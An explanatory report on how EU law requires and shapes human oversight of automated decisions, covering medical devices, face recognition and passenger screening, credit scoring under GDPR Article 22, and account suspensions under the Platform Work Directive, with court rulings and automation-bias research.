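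The guidance treats human oversight as one way to control risk, and ranks the options. Manufacturers should first remove or reduce risks through safe design, then add protective measures such as alarms, and finally provide safety information. For an insulin pump, this means first making it unable to give a wildly excessive dose, then adding an alarm, which relies on the patient to hear it, and finally putting a warning in the manual.

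For highly autonomous surgical robots, the guidance goes further and says that the software should not allow human intervention in critical parts of an operation if this would put the patient at risk. Interrupting the robot halfway through closing an artery, for example, could do more harm than letting it finish. This seems compatible with Article 14, which does not require a power to intervene in every case. But the guidance leaves the critical parts to be identified in the manufacturer's risk assessment. The rule is safe only if the manufacturer identifies them correctly, and a surgeon may see an unexpected bleed that the manufacturer did not foresee.

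When a medical AI system continues to learn after sale, its manufacturer can describe planned changes in advance. If the notified body assessed those changes during the original certification, they do not need a new assessment. Part of the oversight therefore takes place before the change. Monitoring afterwards has to show that the changed system performs as planned, and the AI Act also requires checks for interactions with other AI systems where relevant.

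Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals, to monitor the AI systems they use. This fills part of the gap in device law but does not fit home use well. According to the guidance, a "user" in device law can be a lay person, while the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. A patient who wears an insulin pump at home is therefore not a deployer and, reasonably, has no legal duty to monitor it, but the guidance does not explain whether the clinic that prescribed the pump is the deployer instead. If it is not, nobody has the deployer's duty to ensure that the person who hears the alarm at night is trained and able to respond.

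## Face recognition and air passenger screening: checking each match

When a computer picks someone out of a crowd or a passenger list, EU law generally requires a person to check the match before anyone acts on it. The law is less strict about chest X-rays, which a hospital can let software report without a doctor opening them. For face recognition, the AI Act will require two people to check each match from 2 December 2027, although national law can exempt police and border authorities. For air passengers, a 2016 directive already requires an individual review of every match. In Baum and Laux's terms, these reviewers are in the loop, because no one should act on a match until they confirm it.

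### Two people for each face match

*Article 14*(5) covers remote biometric identification, in which a system compares people's faces or other physical features with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts or makes a decision based on it. Suppose a stadium may lawfully use face recognition to look for banned fans. If the system flags a man at the gate, two such staff members must each confirm the match before a steward turns him away.

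The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, which the EU AI Act calls biometric verification. One example is an airport gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo.

The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These areas include some of the most likely users of face recognition. Article 14 does not define "disproportionate", so one country could require two officers to check a match while another requires only one.

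Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 26*, even an exempt police force may not base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the system's output when it searches recorded footage. Article 5 contains a similar rule for live identification. Both rules are narrower than Article 14(5), which covers any "action or decision". Stopping someone to ask for identification may not count as an adverse legal effect, so in a country that uses the exception, an officer might be able to stop a person because of an alert that nobody has checked.

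Because Article 14 regulates design, a provider could comply by building the system to lock each match until two people have logged in and confirmed it. Under recital 73, one of the two may be the person operating the system, and it may be enough for the system to log both checks automatically. The log would not show whether either person had looked closely at the faces.

### Permission to search is a separate matter

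The Act also requires police to get approval for some searches. A judge who approves a search decides whether police may look for someone, but does not check whether the system has found the right person.

| Rule | Who decides | What they decide | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5, since February 2025 | A court or independent authority | Whether police may search live | Before use; in urgent cases, police must ask within 24 hours |
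| Article 26(10), from December 2027 | A court or administrative authority | Whether police may search recordings for a suspect or convicted person | Before use, or police must ask within 48 hours |
| Article 14(5), from December 2027 | Two trained people | Whether the match is correct | Before anyone acts on it |

Article 5 bans police from using live remote identification in public places except for a few purposes. These include preventing an imminent threat to life and finding someone suspected of a listed crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 5*). The ban applies only if all its elements are present (Future of Privacy Forum, *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*). The stadium is not enforcing the law, so it would fall outside Article 5, but two people would still have to check each match.

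Suppose police expect a kidnapper to pass through a railway station within the hour. If there is no time to get approval first, they can start a live search at 9:00, as long as they ask a judge for approval by 9:00 the next morning. If the system flags a man at 9:20, someone has to check the match within minutes. If the judge later refuses approval, the police must stop the search and delete the data, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35* explains, but they may already have arrested the wrong man. Because the judge's role is to protect the public from unjustified searches, only the reviewers can protect this man from a mistaken match.

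Similarly, the article's 48-hour limit for recorded footage is a deadline for requesting approval, although the European Commission's summary describes it as a deadline for obtaining it. Police need no approval to first identify a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the crime, for example by running a robber's face from a shop camera through a database. Checking the match is especially important in these cases because police may have no other reason to suspect the person matched.

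Under recital 95, which the data protection consultancy DATUREX reproduces, police may not use later searches to get around the limits on live ones. Without this rule, they could record the station and search the footage ten minutes later. Police must also document each later search in the case file and report on these searches every year. Article 26 does not require the reports to state how many matches were wrong, although that figure would help show whether the checks work.

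### Air passengers: a review of every hit

Such figures exist for air travel. Under the Passenger Name Record Directive, airlines send booking data, such as names, itineraries and payment details, to a national Passenger Information Unit. The data arrive 24 to 48 hours before departure, according to the European Commission (2020). Software compares them with lists of wanted people and with criteria that officials set in advance. One criterion is a route longer and more expensive than a tourist or business traveller would normally choose.

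A positive result is called a "hit". Staff must review each hit individually by non-automated means, and it becomes a "match" only if they conclude that the police or another authority may need to act. *Iceland Extends Airport Booking Data Collection* (Teige, 2026) reports that the same arrangement now extends outside the EU, under an agreement with Iceland that took effect on 1 December 2026. The proposed text, in the European Commission's *Agreement between the European Union and Iceland* (2025), requires a human review of each hit and calls the screening "real-time assessment". Reviewers may have a day or more to check a hit, but they do so before it has any consequences at the airport.

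Of all passengers in 2019, the software flagged 0.59% and the units passed on 0.11%, so reviewers dropped about 81% of the hits. In 2018 the percentages were 0.25% and 0.04%, so they dropped 84%.

These reviewers clearly did not approve every hit the software produced. They probably benefit from seeing more than the hit itself. For example, a passenger may share a name with a wanted person, and contact details can show that they are two different people. Reviewers also know that most hits are wrong, which gives them a reason to look closely.

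The figures do not show whether they dropped the right people. No one routinely reviews the other 99.41% of passengers, so this check cannot find a trafficker the software missed. The EDPB, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, said the Commission's small number of case studies had to be considered against the mass of data processed.

### What the Court of Justice requires of reviewers

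The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's passenger data law, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU). The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) upheld the directive, but only by interpreting it narrowly. The judges noted that in 2018 and 2019 at least five out of six people the software identified were false matches. That share is slightly higher than the Commission's percentages imply for 2019. The judges accepted this error rate because people review the hits, and held that the suitability of the system "essentially depends" on that review working properly.

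The judges therefore required member states to give reviewers clear and precise rules. The units need objective criteria for deciding whether a person may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated processing was discriminatory. If the review produces no reasonable suspicion, staff must not pass the match on. They must also document their work, and the authorities that receive a match must, where applicable, prefer the reviewers' conclusion to the software's result.

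Such criteria matter much more when the software has flagged someone for taking an odd route and paying in cash than when a passenger has the same name as a suspect but is 30 years younger. Without guidance, one reviewer might consider the odd route and cash payment suspicious, while another might think the traveller had just found a cheap fare.

The CJEU also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. If nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, the reviewer has little to examine and the passenger has little to challenge in court. The ruling's wording may still allow a model that stays fixed after people approve it, although its results could be just as hard to explain. A face recognition score can also be hard to explain, but the reviewer can at least compare the two faces.

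Besides checking each hit, the units must regularly review the criteria and use their experience to reduce false hits. If a criterion produces 500 hits and reviewers dismiss them all, it is better to change the criterion than to keep paying people to dismiss its hits.

In *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, the digital rights network EDRi criticised the judges for accepting error-prone suspicion as long as a manual review follows. It also doubted that any police database could be free of discrimination. The first objection has some force, because the review is itself an intrusion. At the 2019 rates, officials examined the travel records of about 4,800 people per million and then dropped their cases. Reviewers are badly placed to catch the second problem, discrimination in the database, because they can confirm that a passenger is the person on a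 watchlist but may have no way of knowing whether that person belongs on it.

The judgment sets out what reviewers must look for, but not how many reviewers are needed. Article 14(5) requires two, without giving criteria for the comparison.

### How well people check faces

After a face recognition system searches thousands of pictures, the reviewer must decide whether two of them show the same person. Modern systems are often much better at this than the average human, according to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*. A person and a machine could still do better together than either alone if the person corrected the machine's errors and deferred to it when they were wrong themselves, but people do not know in advance which of the two is wrong.

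Reviewers tend to follow the machine. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an early experiment by Fysh and Bindemann, in which people saw pairs of faces with labels from a fictitious algorithm. The labels were correct in 60% of trials, wrong in 20% and "unresolved" in the rest. Participants were more accurate when the label was correct and less accurate when it was wrong, even though the researchers had told them to ignore it. A rule that only tells reviewers to judge for themselves is therefore unlikely to be enough.

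Hard cases are a particular concern. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) tested people on faces with and without masks in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, and found that the algorithm's decision influenced them more when masks made the comparison harder. The false matches that reach a reviewer are also likely to be hard to judge, since the two people looked similar enough for the system to confuse them.

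In two experiments in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, the average participant who had a system's help still did worse than the system alone, but a relatively skilled subgroup did better with the system than the subgroup or the system did alone. This is a reason to choose reviewers by testing them on face matching, which Article 14(5) allows but does not explicitly require. Job experience is a less reliable guide, since even very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study often erred after a wrong suggestion.

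Having a person check each match can be useful even if the average person makes the system less accurate, because a very accurate system still produces false matches when it searches enough faces. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and the system wrongly flags one in 10,000 of them. That makes ten innocent people, perhaps alongside one real suspect. A reviewer who recognises only half of the errors would spare five people a police stop, but might also reject the correct match.

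### Does a second person help?

A second reviewer helps only to the extent that the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly confirm 4% of false matches (0.2 × 0.2). If they always make the same errors, the figure stays at 20%. If their errors have a correlation of *r*, the share is 0.04 + 0.16*r*, or 12% when *r* is 0.5.

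Showing both reviewers the same suggestion probably increases that correlation. Letting the second reviewer see the first one's answer could be just as harmful. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some first saw a decision attributed to a computer, some saw one attributed to a person, and others saw none. The earlier decision influenced the ratings, and it made no difference whether the volunteers believed a human or a computer had made it. The volunteers were only rating similarity, nobody's liberty was at stake, and the experiment did not test two-person review directly. Still, officer B seems less likely to give an independent opinion if the screen reads "confirmed by officer A". Each officer may also leave the responsibility to the other, a risk that Gaube and colleagues found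 in hiring.

The word "separately" in Article 14(5) supports hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second. Hiding the system's answer is harder, because a face reviewer normally sees a pair of pictures only because the system has matched them, whereas radiologists can read a mammogram before they see the software's result. A deployer could address this by mixing in pairs known to show different people. Reviewers could then no longer assume that every pair was a likely match, and the deployer could measure how often each reviewer mistook one of the added pairs for a match.

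Giving the reviewers different evidence might help even more. One could compare the faces while the other checked whether the suspect was in prison or abroad that day. Passenger reviewers already do something similar when they use contact details to tell apart people who share a name.

Requiring two reviewers to agree increases the number of correct matches they miss. If each independently rejects 10% of correct matches, together they will miss 19%. The extra misses hardly matter in a search for a banned football fan, but they could in a search for an abducted child. This is a better argument for the police exception than saving staff time.

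Speed is another difficulty. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people rely more on the machine under time pressure. A search of recorded footage usually leaves time for two proper checks, but in a live search the person may leave the station within two minutes. One careful check by a skilled officer may then protect that person better than two rushed ones.

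## Credit scoring: when a human must take part in a decision

An online lender can refuse a loan within seconds, and the refusal takes effect at once. Unlike an arrest after a false face match, a refusal is often easy to correct, because the lender can review the file and grant the loan a week later, although that may be too late for some applicants. EU law protects applicants by restricting decisions in which no person takes part and by letting people ask for a human review after a computer has decided.

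### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU described this right as a prohibition in principle. A lender can therefore break the rule even if no applicant objects.

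There are three exceptions. A company may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

A person can therefore take part either when the decision is made or afterwards. The prohibition does not apply if a loan officer genuinely decides each application. When a computer decides under an exception, a person has to step in only if the applicant asks. The GDPR normally gives the lender a month to tell the applicant what it has done about the request, and up to two more months in complex cases.

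### More than a token gesture

Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop, which even a routine sign-off would satisfy. Europe's data protection authorities apply a stricter test. Their guidelines, revised in 2018, require human involvement to be more than a "token gesture". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

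*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document on putting this into practice, likewise takes a "solely" automated decision to mean one without meaningful human intervention. A bank would therefore still fall under Article 22 if a clerk approved every refusal without reading it.

It is harder to tell whether a clerk who opens each file is really deciding anything. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have stopped thinking for themselves, or the system may usually have been right. A bank with the same agreement rate could find out more by hiding the system's recommendation until loan officers had recorded their own decision, or by adding files with known mistakes, as airport scanners sometimes show staff images of fictional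 weapons.

The EDPS advises organisations to presume that a decision is automated when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, and to set up oversight accordingly. This is practical advice, not a legal interpretation, but it is close to the CJEU's approach to credit scores.

### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the lenders made the actual decisions.

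The CJEU disagreed. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The score itself also had to affect people significantly. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The CJEU concluded that when a score plays a "determining role" in granting credit, calculating it is already an automated decision under Article 22.

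The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the rules on automated decisions would not require the agency to explain the score. The bank would have to explain it but generally could not, because the bank did not know how the agency had calculated it.

Human oversight at the end of the process may therefore come too late. If the score almost always determines the bank's answer, the agency has already made the automated decision, even if a bank employee signs every refusal. The agency then needs one of the three exceptions. The German court seriously doubted that national law provided a valid one, because it regulated how companies use scores but not how agencies calculate them.

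A post on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the scores. The judgment sets no threshold for relying "strongly" on a score. A bank that refuses 97% of applicants below a certain score looks much like the banks in the case, but one that refuses 60% of them after considering their income and savings probably does not. The same score could therefore count as a decision at one bank but only as information at another, and the agency may not know which.

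### An explanation that the applicant can use

In a second case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month plan because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. But the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that it was very good.

In its 2025 judgment, the CJEU held that people in her position have a right to an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision. The company must describe, in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell the applicant how different data would have changed the result, for example that the system would have accepted her if it had not recorded an unpaid bill from 2021.

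A company that considers some of this information a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. National law cannot replace this weighing with a general exclusion for trade secrets.

This right makes a later review much more useful. An applicant who knows about the unpaid bill can send the receipt, which gives the reviewer something specific to check. Without an explanation, she can say only that the refusal seems unfair, and the reviewer may well reach the same decision from the same score.

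### Review on request under the new credit rules

The European Union's new Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), gives consumers a more specific right. Member states had to pass the necessary laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). The directive has no minimum loan size and generally covers credit of up to €100,000 (Library of Congress, 2023).

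Article 18 lets consumers request an explanation of the credit assessment, give their own view, and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. These rights apply whenever the assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". This condition is much broader than the one in Article 22, which covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A consumer can therefore ask for a review even if a loan officer carefully considered the score before refusing, and doesn't have to argue that the officer's role was merely token.

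If a lender rejects an application, it must inform the consumer without delay. If it used automated processing, it must also tell the consumer about this, the right to a human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision. However, Article 18 sets no deadline for the review. It also does not require a different person to carry it out, so a lender could send the file back to the officer who refused the loan.

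Mistaken approvals are harder to put right. Once a consumer has signed, the lender cannot use its own incorrect assessment as a reason to cancel the loan or worsen its terms, unless the consumer knowingly hid or falsified information. This protects borrowers from the lender's mistake, but those who cannot afford the repayments still have the debt. Consumers are also unlikely to contest an approval. Human oversight meant to prevent people from borrowing too much therefore has to take place before the contract is signed.

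The right may not yet be available everywhere. Austria implemented the directive through a new consumer credit act, according to *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), a press release from the Handelsverband, the country's retail association. In early October, Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026) reported that Brussels had given Spain two months to adapt its rules. Radar Digital's *BNPL in the EU* (2026) found that implementation still varied between countries two days after the start date. Because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private lenders, consumers in countries that are late in implementing it may have to rely on Article 22 for now.

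From December 2027, credit-scoring systems will also have to meet the AI Act's requirements for human oversight. In 2025, the European Banking Authority compared the Act with EU banking and payments law and found no significant contradictions, so banks should be able to comply with both. The comparison did not specify how many decisions a person should check.

Article 22 may become less strict. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of cases in which companies may fully automate decisions. This proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments of July 2026. It would let an automated decision count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Under the current text, a lender may struggle to show that automation is necessary when loan officers could do the same work. Without this obstacle, more applicants would have to rely on requesting a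 review after the decision.

### Did professionals correct a discriminatory system?

These rules assume that a person who takes part can make the decision fairer. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this assumption with hiring and lending professionals. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the three-step experiment.

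First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. To measure how well they would do a job, the researchers had them add up sets of four numbers for five minutes. To measure how reliably they would repay a loan, the researchers lent them 100 units later worth real money. The loan grew to 300 units, and the participants chose how much to give back.

The researchers then trained two kinds of AI system on the results. The "generic" systems, which used gender and nationality among other things, strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" systems left out both characteristics.

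Finally, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. 460 decided alone, 474 saw grades from a fair system, and 477 saw grades from a generic one. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose performed better. The researchers told those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

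Despite this warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the generic systems as the fair ones. When deciding alone, they favoured women and Germans. With a fair system, the bias towards women disappeared, but the bias towards Germans did not decrease. With a generic system, they discriminated against women instead.

Unlike the radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions about mammograms, these professionals often ignored the AI. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either kind of system. They overrode it partly to suit their own preferences, so their involvement added human bias without removing the AI's.

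In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and put the company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Without that feedback, a loan officer who refuses good customers may never find out, because the bank does not see whether those customers would have repaid.

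The experiment was simpler than real lending. Participants saw a short table of characteristics instead of bank statements, and had to choose one of two applicants, whereas a bank can accept or refuse both. They could not ask for documents or talk to the applicants. The results are therefore weak evidence about specialists who investigate contested refusals, but stronger evidence against expecting staff to correct a biased system just because someone has told them about the bias. More studies would help, since Kaya and Bogers (2026) observe that comparisons of the fairness of human, AI and combined decisions remain scarce in hiring.

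### Does human oversight legitimise flawed systems?

In 2022 the American researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 policies calling for human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. The policies may therefore do harm by making flawed systems seem acceptable. An agency can point to the person who has the final say, and that person risks becoming the "liability sponge" that Fink describes.

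Green proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public should be able to review this justification before the agency goes ahead.

The argument applies quite well to Article 22, although Green's survey was about governments and most lenders are private. The prohibition does not apply to a decision that a human meaningfully reviews, so a lender gains legally from adding a reviewer. If regulators cannot tell a meaningful reviewer from a token one, lenders have a reason to choose the cheaper one. The SCHUFA judgment limits this strategy because a signature at the bank does not change the fact that the credit agency produced the score automatically.

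Others would keep human oversight but demand more of it. In a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, Walter (2023) recommends testing oversight and not relying on it if it fails to prevent harm or makes matters worse. Like Green, Walter wants evidence, but does not require public approval. Johann Laux, whose proposal the EDPS summarises, would design institutions on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or biased. Organisations would rotate supervisors, have several people take decisions together, and publish test results. People could challenge the outcome in court.

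The Berlin research institute HIIG concludes in a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. A self-employed applicant with one bad year may be a good borrower for reasons that a standard form does not capture. But a person can be useful in some cases and still fail to notice that a system discriminates, so the study does not refute Green.

A stronger reply is that if lenders stopped using scores, the people deciding alone might be flawed too. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who decided alone also discriminated. Evidence that oversight fails is therefore a good reason not to count it as a safeguard, but it does not show that a lender should stop using scores. Showing that would require comparing decisions made by the system and its overseer together with those of loan officers working alone.

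### What a reviewer needs

The EDPS accepts much of this criticism. In its 2025 paper, it warns against using people as a safety net for a defective system, and in a later checklist it adds that a system should not be in use yet if it often needs human intervention to work correctly. The 2025 paper adopts the four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues, but makes organisations responsible for creating them. A bank, for example, would have to let reviewers see the reasons for a score. It would also have to let them reverse a refusal without asking the team that runs the scoring model, and without fearing for their jobs if the borrower later defaults. For decisions like credit scoring, where people have no natural baseline of their own, the EDPS sees clear advantages in models that are simple enough to understand directly.

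The EDPS also recommends realistic time limits, expertise in the field, and training on cases in which the system failed. It cites research showing that direct experience of such failures can reduce automation bias. A bank could have new reviewers work through ten past refusals that turned out to be wrong. When the bank updates the system, it should also reconsider how people oversee it, because the new version may make different mistakes from those in the old examples.

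None of this binds a lender, but a bank that met these conditions could more easily show a regulator that its human review was more than a token gesture.

### Comparing approval, review on request and group checks

A lender can use people in three main ways, and each finds different mistakes.

| | Approval of each case | Review on request | Checks of group outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Before the applicant gets an answer | After a refusal, if the applicant asks | On a schedule or when the figures change |
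| What it can find | Mistakes visible in a single file | Mistakes that the applicant knows about | Differences between groups, such as women and men |
| What it tends to miss | Patterns across many files | Wrongful approvals, and refusals that nobody contests | Individual mistakes that barely affect the average |

Suppose a lender's system refuses 3,000 applications a month, 150 of them wrongly. If loan officers spent ten minutes checking each refusal before it went out, they would need 500 hours a month. They could in principle catch all 150 mistakes, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that they would miss many of them.

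Review on request costs much less, because the lender has only 150 files to review if 5% of refused applicants ask. But if wrongly refused applicants are no more likely to ask than the others, only seven or eight of the 150 mistakes reach a reviewer. Even if they are four times as likely to ask, 120 mistakes never reach one. People who are short of time, speak the language poorly or expect to lose are probably less likely to ask, so the remaining mistakes may fall mostly on the people they harm most. A clear explanation with every refusal would help, as would a button that requests a review without a letter or phone call.

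Neither method is good at finding discrimination, which can usually be seen only by looking across many applicants. Group checks should cover the final decisions as well as the system's recommendations, because the professionals in the experiment applied their own preferences. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend reviewing overrides for the same reason.

Group checks can help people the lender has already refused as well as future applicants, because the lender can reverse its refusals. If a lender finds in June that its system has been underrating part-time income since March, it can reopen the refusals from those months without waiting for anyone to complain. The benefit shrinks with each month of delay, as more of these applicants borrow elsewhere or give up.

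A lender could save its officers' time by requiring their advance approval only for decisions in unclear cases. The EDPS suggests something similar for welfare benefits, where a system should alert a person if, for example, income records conflict with what the claimant declared. But a case can look clear even when the file is wrong. If a credit agency has mixed up two people with the same name, the system may refuse one of them with high confidence. Such an error would hardly change the averages, and the applicant may be the only person who can tell that the debt belongs to someone else.

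## Platform work: human decisions on dismissal and a review every two years

A courier whose delivery app wrongly blocks their account loses income until someone corrects the mistake. The Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*) addresses such cases by setting the frequency, scope and human involvement of oversight in a single law. A person must make any decision to suspend or end an account. The platform must answer a request for review within two weeks, and at least every two years it must evaluate how its automated systems affect the people who work through it.

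EU countries had to put these rules into national law by 2 December 2026, but only four did so on time. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

### Which decisions need a person

The directive covers two kinds of system. Monitoring systems track or evaluate people's work, for example by recording how quickly a courier delivers. Decision-making systems take or support decisions that significantly affect people, such as who gets a job, how much it pays and whether an account stays open. Neither kind has to use AI, so a rule that automatically blocks every driver rated below 4.5 stars is covered. The directive also covers systems that only support decisions, so a platform cannot avoid it by having a manager approve the result.

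| Layer | What it covers | When | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation (Article 10) | Effects of individual decisions that either kind of system takes or supports | Regularly, and at least every two years | The platform and workers' representatives |
| Oversight (Article 10) | The same decisions | No stated frequency | Trained staff who can override the system |
| Human decision (Article 10) | Restricting, suspending or ending an account or contract, and anything equally harmful | When the decision is made | A human being |
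| Explanation (Article 11) | Any decision that a decision-making system takes or supports | Without undue delay | A contact person at the platform |
| Review on request (Article 11) | The same decisions | Answer within two weeks of the request | The platform |

The volume of decisions helps explain why only the most harmful ones need a person every time. Suppose a platform suspends 2,000 accounts a month. Spending ten minutes on each decision would take 333 hours, the work of about two full-time employees. If the platform also allocates 100,000 deliveries a day, spending ten seconds on each would occupy about 35 people, and ten seconds is too short for much judgement.

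The boundary between the two groups is not always clear. According to the directive's preamble, restricting an account includes limiting someone's access to work assignments. Giving one delivery to Ana instead of Ben is surely not a restriction. But if software offers Ben fewer deliveries for a month because he turned some down, it has arguably restricted his account, in which case a person should have made that decision.

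The requirement for a human decision has no exception for emergencies. If a passenger reports at 3 a.m. that a driver has threatened them, software may alert an employee within seconds, but the employee must decide whether to suspend the account. A platform that operates at night therefore needs someone on duty with the authority to make that decision.

Platforms must provide enough staff for oversight and evaluation, with the competence, training and the authority to override automated decisions. The directive also protects these staff from dismissal or disciplinary measures for doing this work. Such protection could have helped the Polish employment advisers whose managers discouraged them from overriding an algorithm. It is unclear whether this protection extends to an employee who only decides on suspensions. A platform might give such an employee 500 cases to clear in a shift, and a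 court would then have to determine whether a human had actually made the decisions.

### The Uber and Ola judgments

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal addressed that question on 4 April 2023, in three linked cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One case concerned four Uber drivers, three in the UK and one in Portugal. According to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, Uber sent them notices that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud, without any personal contact.

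The drivers asked for information about their data and the decisions. Under the GDPR, their right to learn the logic behind a decision depended largely on whether it was solely automated. Uber said its employees had reviewed the software's findings. The lower court accepted this, but the appeal judges found on the facts that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as the barrister Turner (2023) reports.

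The judges also treated several decisions other than dismissals as automated, including assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and calculating "fraud probability scores", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The fraud scores were at issue in the case against Ola, in which drivers also asked about their "earning profile", as WageIndicator describes. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) notes that the court granted most of the drivers' requests for information. The court also held that trade secrets do not justify withholding information needed to explain an algorithmic decision, according to Eurofound (2023), the EU agency for living and working conditions.

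Later in 2023, a district court found that, for two of the drivers, Uber had not complied with the order to provide explanations. Uber had to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to ADCU, a union for app drivers and couriers.

The judgments interpret the GDPR and do not bind courts in other countries. But a court deciding whether a suspension was "taken by a human being" under the directive would probably ask similar questions. A platform would have a stronger case if its reviewers opened the trip records, asked the driver for an explanation and sometimes rejected the software's flags.

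In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over automated account deactivations between 2018 and 2022. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French data protection authority (CNIL), the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended accounts for suspected fraud and when it suspended or permanently closed them for low ratings.

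Uber has appealed. Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company denies ever automating permanent deactivations. Uber also said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. These points may affect the size of the fine. Under the directive, however, the length of a suspension would not matter, because a person has to decide on temporary ones too.

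The French complaint dates from 2020, so the drivers waited six years for this decision. Regulators can change what a company does in future, but a driver who cannot pay this month's rent needs a much faster remedy.

### Two weeks for an answer

For the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing to pay for completed work, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can discuss them with a contact person and request a review. The platform then has two weeks to send a precise, reasoned written reply. This is stricter than the new consumer credit rules, which set no deadline for a review.

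Two weeks is still a long time to go without income, and Article 11 does not require the platform to reopen the account while it considers the request. The person who made the decision may also review it, as under the consumer credit rules.

The deadlines for correcting a decision and for replying to a request are also poorly aligned. Under the text published in November 2024, a platform must correct a decision that infringes someone's rights within two weeks of making it, but has two weeks from receiving the request to reply. If a courier complains ten days after a suspension, the platform has four days left to correct it but fourteen to reply. A national law could solve this by starting both periods on the day of the request, with a shorter period for suspensions.

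Mistakes may be common enough to make a quick review worthwhile. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. These are workers' own accounts from outside the EU, so they are only a rough guide to how often European platforms make mistakes.

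The rights in Article 11 do not extend to self-employed people who are "business users" under another EU regulation, broadly those who sell goods or services to consumers through an online platform. A self-employed driver may fit that description and would then have to use that regulation's complaint procedure. The rule that a human must decide on suspensions has no such exclusion.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

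Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the directive's December deadline, according to a count by the news site EUobserver cited in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had adopted parts of the directive. About ten other countries had finished consulting employers and unions or published plans.

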